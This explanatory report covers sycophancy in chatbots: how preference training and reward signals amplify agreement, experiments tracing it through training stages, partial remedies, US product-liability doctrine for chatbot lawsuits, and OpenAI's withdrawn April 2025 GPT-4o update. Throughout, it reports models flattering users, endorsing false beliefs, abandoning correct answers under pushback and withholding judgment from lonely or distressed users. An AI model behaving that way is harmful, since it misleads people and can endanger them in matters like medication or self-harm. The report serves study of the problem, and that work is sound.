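# Sycophancy and engagement optimisation in chatbots, and product-liability claims for the harm they cause

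## How chatbots are trained and what product liability requires

In chatbot research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes, feels or has done when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped taking my blood-pressure tablets because I feel fine. Good call, right?" A sycophantic reply would congratulate the user on listening to their body, while a candid one would explain that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so feeling fine is no reason to stop, and suggest ringing the doctor today. Since 2024, users and bereaved families have argued in American courts that chatbots harmed people because of how companies designed them, and some name sycophancy as a defect. To follow that argument, readers need to know how companies train chatbots and what an injured person must prove under product-liability law.

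### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that agrees. The researchers count this as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer, 6, when nobody has suggested another. Without that check, a study would confuse sycophancy with ignorance.

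A model can also give a correct answer and then retract it under pushback, such as when the user asks "Are you sure?" without offering new evidence. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call this stance instability, and they exclude cases where the model changes its answer because the user has supplied a better argument. Inflated praise is a separate behaviour, since a model may correct a user's arithmetic and still call them brilliant.

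The form of sycophancy that matters most for the lawsuits is uncritical approval of the user's conduct or feelings. Researchers call this social sycophancy, which *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes as excessive preservation of the user's desired self-image. The usual tests miss it because there is no factual claim to mark wrong when, for example, someone asks whether they were right to cut off their sister. A benchmark for social sycophancy, summarised in *PARROT* (2025), put 10,404 queries to 11 models and found that they affirmed users far more often than humans did when giving advice. Studies use both narrow and broad definitions of sycophancy (*Claim Framing* itself uses a narrow one, changes in factual answers), so their rates often cannot be compared.

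A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. Li and colleagues propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image; the model has shifted towards it; and the shift has reduced accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. A reply to the tablet question could say that daily pills are tiresome and still tell the user to ring the doctor. It would not be sycophantic, because it acknowledges the user's feelings and keeps the correction. The rule is sensible, but its last condition calls for judgment, and there is little evidence that people can apply it consistently. Li and colleagues tested it on 48 items and call the result preliminary. A jury deciding whether a chatbot's encouragement went too far will have to make much the same judgment.

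Engagement optimisation is a company's practice of training or designing a product to raise measures of use such as session length, return visits or positive reactions. Sycophancy is a property of the chatbot's replies, and either can occur without the other. A company that trains only on the choices of hired raters, and never checks how long anyone stays, can still produce a sycophantic model if those raters prefer answers that side with the user. Another company can lengthen sessions with reminders, or with a story that breaks off at a tense moment, while its model endorses nothing false. The two overlap where a company trains on users' positive reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot flattered someone has therefore not yet proved that its maker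 was trying to keep that person using it longer.

### How training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Nobody rates its replies at this stage, so users' approval has no influence. The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which OpenAI says come from people or existing models. Here approval influences the model indirectly, through the taste of whoever writes or selects the examples.

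The next stage is preference training, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. This is the first stage at which people's approval directly influences training, and its effect depends on why raters choose as they do. If they even slightly favour answers that share the user's view, the data will include that bias along with their preference for clear and correct answers.

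Nobody could hire enough raters to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers build a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater will choose one answer over the other:

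P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't show whether an answer scored well for being right or for being pleasant to read.

In the optimisation step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the original model. A smaller penalty allows stronger optimisation for reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreement already present in the scores.

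The reward can draw on more than the judgments of hired raters. OpenAI says it combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such a signal trains the model partly on the approval of ordinary users during their own conversations.

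Usage data typically enters later, in the A/B test, a live trial in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users and measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The test does not change the model itself, but it helps the company decide whether to release it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A company that keeps whichever version people use more at each update is selecting for use, even if no usage figure ever went into the reward. OpenAI's description covers only its own process in the spring of 2025, and other companies may weigh or order these steps differently.

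### What a plaintiff must show

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014), and the rules differ by state. California's rules are the main example here because many of the chatbot cases are in its courts. In outline, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant sold a product, that the product had a defect, and that the defect caused an injury.

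Courts long limited the term "product" to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software as a service or a means of conveying ideas. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), some courts have recently accepted that software, or particular functions of it, can be a product, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot app's design features to proceed on that basis.

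Causation can be just as hard to prove. California asks whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a driver blamed the design of her car for her broken ankles. The court agreed with the manufacturer on one point of law, that a defect in the car was not a legal cause if the crash would have broken her ankles anyway. A chatbot company can similarly argue that a user who was already ill or in despair would have come to harm without the chatbot. As for injury, the Congressional Research Service's survey describes strict liability as covering physical injury and property damage, which fits a death more easily than a delusion or a ruined friendship, although plaintiffs also commonly seek money for emotional harm.

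Strict product liability makes a seller liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. In the founding case, from 1963, a man was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him in the forehead. California's highest court held the manufacturer liable even though a lower court had found no negligence. A negligence claim depends on the maker's conduct. For example, a woman sued Ford for negligence after her car rolled backwards because the transmission had only seemed to be in "Park". Her evidence included proof that Ford knew of the fault and had changed it in later models.

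The Congressional Research Service found, however, that many courts apply negligence reasoning to claims about design and warnings while still calling the liability strict. Most chatbot claims concern design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a lighter whose safety latch has fallen off, while a design defect affects the whole product line.

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff may use either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the model instruction that judges read to juries, extends this to misuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. A bus passenger who was thrown from her seat in a sharp turn, with no grab bar within reach, could rely on this test. She needed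 only photographs of the interior, since jurors know what riding a bus is like. But in *Soule*, the court held that the test did not apply because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision.

Courts judge such cases by the risk-benefit test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors may weigh how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. In *Soule*, the jury heard experts compare the Camaro's frame and bracket with the Ford Mustang's. California's version of the test is unusually favorable to plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Most states now use some version of the risk-benefit test in place of the consumer-expectations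 test.

It is not obvious which test suits a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use one, so jurors may well have expectations about how it should behave, but the way training produces a given reply is highly technical. Plaintiffs' lawyers avoid the choice by pleading both tests. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, describes a complaint by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. They allege that ChatGPT fell short of ordinary expectations of safety and that its risks outweighed its benefits. As safer designs, they point to a system that ends conversations about self-harm and to better crisis referral. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no programmer wrote the line of code behind a particular reply, so a plaintiff may struggle to say what the alternative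 design would have been. This objection is stronger against a claim about the wording of one answer than against a claim about a missing safeguard or a reward signal that the company could have left out.

A seller can be liable for failure to warn if it does not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. In an Alabama case, a family put up a smoke detector in a spot where smoke does not easily circulate, and people died in a fire two days later. The leaflet mentioned the danger, but in small, tight print among many other warnings, and the court let a jury decide whether that was enough. California's version, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), covers risks that were knowable from generally accepted science when the product went on sale and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised. A company that releases a model after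 researchers have documented sycophancy and its effects will therefore find it harder to call the risk unknowable.

One defence from outside product law is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes that the statute does not protect information the service itself developed. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that AI-generated content "almost certainly" falls outside this protection, but acknowledged that no court had definitively settled the matter.

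The First Amendment protects speech against the government, including against damages a court imposes for what someone said. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that users have a right to receive what its chatbot generates. The judge let the company assert that right on users' behalf but was not prepared to hold that the output is protected speech.

Many of the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss (called demurrers in California), which ask a judge to end a case early. The judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. If they would, the case can continue, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything about the chatbot.

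### Three senses of "intended"

The question of whether companies meant their chatbots to flatter comes up throughout the research and the lawsuits, but people often use "meant" in different senses. For example, a maker of sleeping pills intends them to cause drowsiness. A maker of allergy pills may know that its product causes drowsiness and accept that side effect because the pills stop the sneezing. A maker that first learns of the drowsiness from customers' complaints neither intended nor foresaw it.

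Public statements rarely make clear which of these is meant. OpenAI wrote that its April 2025 update had flattered users and fuelled their anger "in ways that were not intended". This denies that OpenAI sought the behaviour but leaves open whether anyone at the company foresaw it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec told models "don't be sycophantic". That rule is decent evidence that OpenAI did not set out to build a model that flattered users, but much weaker evidence about what the people who chose the reward signals expected.

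In principle, a plaintiff can win a strict-liability claim over a design defect that nobody wanted or foresaw. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the source of the state's two design-defect tests, the Supreme Court of California said that jurors should look at the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. What the company knew still matters in a negligence claim, and a failure-to-warn claim depends on what it could have known.

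California allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, only on clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice", according to the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*. Malice includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The Supreme Court of California has held that drunk driving can qualify, even if the driver did not intend to hurt anyone. By the same reasoning, a side effect that a company knew of and accepted could be enough, but one that it never foresaw could not. The company must have known of the danger, and proof that it deliberately made its chatbot agreeable does not establish that it realised agreement could hurt someone. An employee's misconduct also does not automatically count as the employer's. The company must, for instance,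 have authorised or ratified it, which gives plaintiffs a reason to ask who approved a launch and what they had read.

Claims of deception can also depend on what the seller knew. Fraudulent misrepresentation requires that the seller knew a statement was false, and a group of dairy farmers proved it against a silo manufacturer using internal memoranda that contradicted the company's advertising. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the seller should have known. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices that its attorney general can enforce, and in many states consumers can sue under it too. These statutes vary in how much the seller's state of mind matters.

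## Experiments on why training with human approval produces agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward it and preference training strengthens their bias. Experiments and mathematical analysis support this account, but studies from 2026 also found substantial sycophancy in models that had not yet gone through preference training. Rater approval is one of several causes, and developers control some of the others more directly.

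### Early tests

Perez and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wrote one of the first tests of sycophancy. A user describes their background and views, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's views would agree with them about half the time. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study found that large models already agreed with the user's stated opinion after pretraining, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

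Other companies' models behaved differently. In a 2023 post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models. Two of them agreed with the user roughly 53% to 57% of the time, barely above chance. The two experiments may not be comparable, because Anthropic's model with "zero steps" of RLHF may already have had some tuning on sample conversations with a polite assistant, which could have taught it to agree. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Flan-PaLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on example answers (the stage before preference training), repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the pretrained model it came from.

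Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five released assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on more ordinary requests. When asked for feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions, the assistants were more positive about the same text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants often used the wrong name in their analysis, even though they could identify the real author if asked.

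To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the human rater had picked. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that an answer would be picked, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

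The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on this data, had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's error with its scores for answers that corrected it. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower than the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers generally preferred the helpful corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to somebody else, so a wish to be flattered can't explain their mistakes. They may have found the sycophantic answer's argument convincing or shared the misconception.

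Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). This reduced agreement with wrong suggestions and repetition of mistakes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contributed too.

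### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues set out to explain when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Their analysis begins with the quantity that preference training tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a smaller penalty. Shapira and colleagues call the starting model the base model, but it has usually already been fine-tuned.

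For any prompt, the probabilities that maximise this quantity are:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^β, about 7.4 when β is 2.

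Now let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The central theorem gives the change in how often the model agrees:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Agreement rises if the covariance, measured across the starting model's answers, is positive, and falls if it is negative. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak (β is small), agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections.

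Average scores can mislead under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives very large weight to a few top-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% are superb and score 3. The mean score is 1 for agreement and 0.15 for correction, and at β = 1 agreement does rise. At β = 2 it falls, because the superb corrections now dominate. Similarly, a few charming but wrong answers could raise agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

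The gap in reward comes only from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, the learned reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of a rater picking the agreeing answer, taken over all such pairs, is above zero. If the model fits them only roughly, the average must be far enough above zero to outweigh the error. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average, if they win narrowly and lose a few heavily.

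Training can turn a modest bias among raters into a model that almost always agrees. Suppose 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. The reward model then scores that answer higher by the log-odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the user's false belief 40% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Training multiplies those odds by e^(β × 0.5). At β = 2 the multiplier is about 2.7, which raises the odds to 1.8 and the rate of agreement to about 64%. At β = 6 the multiplier is about 20, and the rate reaches 93%.

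By contrast, a starting model that agrees only 2% of the time reaches about 5% at β = 2. This model is confident, meaning that it gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user believes, so training has few agreeing answers to promote. In the theorem, the size of the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement, so it is largest when the model agrees about half the time. Preference training should therefore do the most harm on questions where the model had no firm answer before training. Such questions are probably more common in advice about a family quarrel than in arithmetic. But confidence only slows the effect, because the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor, and at β = 6 the 2% becomes 29%.

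Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the raters' bias and returns agreement to 40%. They prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one leaves the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty does not reduce agreement below the initial 40%. It also requires software that can reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement, and the model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. The researchers have not trained a model with the penalty.

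The researchers tested the amplification by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistake or an unfounded challenge, then scoring the answers with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. One weakness is that the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets, so the scores may partly reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The reward models were also small, at up to 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones may behave differently.

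The reason raters favour agreement is less certain. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may pick the more supportive answer out of politeness, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. This is still a conjecture, but it is relevant to companies that train on live user reactions, because their users always judge replies to their own prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could also change what raters reward. If many raters worked under the same strain, their errors would lean in the same direction and would not average out. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

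### Sycophancy before preference training

The theorems describe how training amplifies agreement that a model already shows. To find out where that agreement comes from, researchers need copies of a model from each stage of its training, which only a few developers publish. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three such families of models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and measured each copy's agreement with opinions, social sycophancy and response to pushback on factual answers. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

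The pretrained models scored between 41% and 53% on social sycophancy, and fine-tuning raised their scores to between 75% and 84%. Yang and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to measure sycophancy in the training data. The fine-tuning examples were about as sycophantic on average as the preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. The researchers conclude that developers' choices of training material may be more to blame than human preferences.

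That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning material. Those models had gone through preference training, so raters' approval could have entered the data through them. A preliminary check did not support this suspicion, since a set of real human preferences scored lower on the researchers' measure than either kind of training data. But the check could not settle the question without the other companies' records.

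Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested 13 copies of models from five families and separated two situations. In one, the question contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already gave such claims some weight, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". A model could plausibly learn this from ordinary text, in which professors are more often right.

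In the other situation, the user objects after the model has answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training changed its answers more often than its pretrained version did. If the user's reply named a wrong alternative, the further-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Several did so almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would rarely give up the answers it was surest of. Preference training was not always responsible. In one model family, fine-tuning produced the most compliant version, and preference training then made it less compliant.

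*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) likewise found that pretrained models generally give way much less. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 copies of models from 30 lines of development and found that yielding usually appeared before post-training, which then increased or reduced it. A difference in method may explain the conflict. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it, so the verdict it had to defend was not necessarily its own. In one scenario, someone puts peanuts in the cookies of a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user then argues that this was acceptable.

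Huang and Cai also show that pretraining is no longer clearly separate from later training on instructions. In one OLMo model, whose developer publishes its training data, the measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developer mixed instructions and replies into the later part of pretraining. Two models with the same average score could also yield on quite different questions, even if they came from the same pretrained model. A company therefore cannot rely on tests of a related model to find out where its own will fail.

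The clearest evidence against preference training comes from a study without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines another OLMo model. For half of its preference data, the developers labelled a large model's replies as preferred and a much smaller model's as rejected, on the reasonable assumption that the large model writes better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. After training on the full preference data, the OLMo model's rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32%.

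The data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it was conversations with more than one exchange, and users corrected a fact in just 11 cases, none with a sycophantic result. Yet when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the pairs from the large and small models, so that training favoured the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 further training runs, the difference between the two source models predicted much of the new model's sycophancy. The tendency seems to be spread thinly across many harmless-looking replies.

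Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo model and found that preference training added only 3.3 points on their factual test. Their result and Blank's can both be right, because the tests used different questions and different kinds of pressure. Before preference training, the model scored about 60% on Yang's test and 12% on Blank's. A court that hears a figure for how much one stage of training "causes" sycophancy should ask which test produced it.

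### Emotion, long conversations and memory

Training also interacts with what a chatbot knows about its user. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model commented on each post twice, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. In one post, a juror hides that they know the defendant, a bully from college, and pushes the jury to convict. One model called the narrator's conduct highly unethical, but told the user that the experience must have been surprising and intense.

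Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its judgment from the user in 27.7% of the posts where it had faulted the narrator. The figure was 40.6% for GPT-5 and 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Changes in the other direction were far rarer. This comparison measures each model against its own judgment when nobody's feelings are at stake. If human answers were the standard, a model could appear sycophantic simply because its moral views differ from people's.

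The researchers then added a line about the user's recent mood. Loneliness raised the rate of withheld judgments by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, and distress by 10.3. Joy raised it by 7.8 points, so mentioning any mood accounted for much of the effect. In a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models stopped taking a position more often than they switched from disagreement to endorsement, which they seldom did. A user could easily mistake the lack of a position for balance.

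This experiment shows when sycophancy gets worse, but not which stage of training is responsible. The personality a developer chooses for a model may be part of the cause. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that expressions of sadness made models less accurate and more likely to agree with false beliefs, and that fine-tuning for warmth made this worse.

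Evidence on memory is indirect, because no model in the study had a real history with the person it was answering. The researchers instead put the user's mood in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation, because a product with a memory feature might store such facts similarly. They got broadly similar results when the user mentioned the mood in conversation, though Claude was noticeably more sensitive to that version.

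Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies, one of them running to 25 turns, in which repeated pushback overturned more answers. This supports the idea that pressure accumulates. But these tests are a poor guide to the months of daily use alleged in some of the lawsuits, where the user may be confiding in the chatbot instead of arguing with it.

### Features inside the model

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in a model's internal activity. They run the model on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and record the average difference in that activity. They can then add this difference, called a direction, to the model's activity as it writes, or subtract it. If the replies become more or less sycophantic, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour.

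Yang and colleagues tried this in a small experiment with 20 prompts, where increasing sycophancy proved easier than reducing it. Adding the direction raised one model's sycophancy score from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 and another's from 21.5 to 41.8, but barely changed the third's. Subtracting it lowered all three scores by 5 to 11 points, though only the largest reduction was clearly more than noise. Coherence fell by up to three points.

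Sycophancy may not have a single internal feature that could be removed. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were so alike that a program reading only the text could identify the mode just 57.8% of the time. The models' internal activity, however, separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* also found that different biases had different directions in the models' internal activity, even where the outward behaviour was similar.

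These findings are compatible with the explanations based on training, because a direction inside a model that helps produce sycophantic replies must have come from some stage of training. The findings also mean that a fix for one kind of sycophancy may not affect another, and that someone reading transcripts may be unable to tell which kind a user encountered.

### Test scores and remedies

The newest commercial models tested in this research are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Their makers have since released newer models, so the 27.7% and 40.6% in the Reddit experiment describe an earlier generation of products. These figures also do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers chose posts that invite criticism. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers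 measure sycophancy and object that existing studies do not check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

Several remedies work in part:

| Remedy | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples where a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion | Models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often | Needs an extra round of training; the tests covered opinions and simple sums |
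| Prompting the reward model to value truthfulness | Less sycophancy than with the ordinary reward model | An ideal judge that always chose the truthful answer did far better |
| Removing suspect preference data | Weak effect after removing up to 60,000 examples | Discards useful data along with the harmful |
| Penalising agreement during training | Theory predicts no increase over the starting model | Needs a reliable detector of agreement |
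| Steering internal activity | Recovers some answers lost to bias | Leaves errors, and can spoil some correct answers |

Blank and colleagues almost eliminated the behaviour by swapping the preference labels, but this also trained the model towards the replies of a much weaker one, so no developer would adopt it as a fix. It is more practical to draw the preferred replies from many models instead of a single sycophantic one. Training only on data collected this way produced less than half of the increase.

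Yao and colleagues found that further training made models much firmer in their answers, whether right or wrong. A firmer model resists a user's good corrections as well as bad suggestions, but a simple count of how often a model changes its answer would score this as an improvement. The better aim is a model that changes its answer when given a good reason, but not just because the user is displeased. None of the models they tested did this consistently.

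A plaintiff who must point to a safer design can use these results as evidence that developers had ways to reduce sycophancy, at least in research models. The results do not establish that any of these methods would have changed a particular conversation, and most of the methods address false statements more directly than uncritical emotional support.

### Whether anyone had to want it

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. The developers of OLMo were training it to write better answers, and their data contained no sycophantic exchanges for a reviewer to catch. The raters in Anthropic's data also rewarded truthfulness, and nobody had asked them to favour agreement. Mathematically, sycophancy requires only a modest preference for agreement among raters and enough optimisation pressure. A plaintiff therefore cannot infer from a chatbot's flattery alone that its maker intended it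 to flatter.

Sharma and colleagues published their findings in October 2023, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen sycophancy. Unintended behaviour can also result from deliberate choices, such as which model writes the example answers, how hard to optimise and whether to test the result on a user who sounds lonely.

Most experiments that trace sycophancy through training used small open models, because their developers publish what commercial companies keep private. These experiments show what can happen in training, but a court needs a company's own records, such as OpenAI's account of the update it withdrew in April 2025, to learn what happened inside a particular product and who knew about it.

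## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company published two explanations, and in November the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. These accounts describe how OpenAI changed the model's training, which tests it ran and why it released the update. They indicate that some staff had doubts before the launch, but that the company gave more weight to evidence that users liked the new version. They contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter its users.

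### The release and the rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

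Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was therefore fully live for roughly four days, so a plaintiff whose conversations with ChatGPT ran for months cannot blame this version alone.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report after an outage. Most of what outsiders know about the update's training comes from that post.

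### What OpenAI had changed

The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and new ways of using feedback from users. OpenAI had tested each change separately and found it beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination had made the model sycophantic.

The change that OpenAI describes most fully is the added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose ChatGPT has two possible replies to the cereal-cafe question, one candid and one flattering. The primary signal scores the candid reply 3 points higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 5 points higher. If the primary signal has two-thirds of the weight and the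 thumbs signal one-third, the candid reply wins narrowly:

(2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 5) = +0.33

Now suppose that memory lets the model flatter more personally, by mentioning the user's years in catering, and that this widens the flattering reply's lead on the thumbs signal to 7 points:

(2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 7) = −0.33

The flattering reply now scores higher than the candid one, so training makes replies like it more likely. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen nothing wrong. With only the thumbs signal added, the candid reply still scores higher, and with only the memory added, the primary signal alone determines which reply scores higher.

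OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. The data may have looked harmless and still made the model more sycophantic, as training replies did in the OLMo experiments, though nothing OpenAI has published confirms this.

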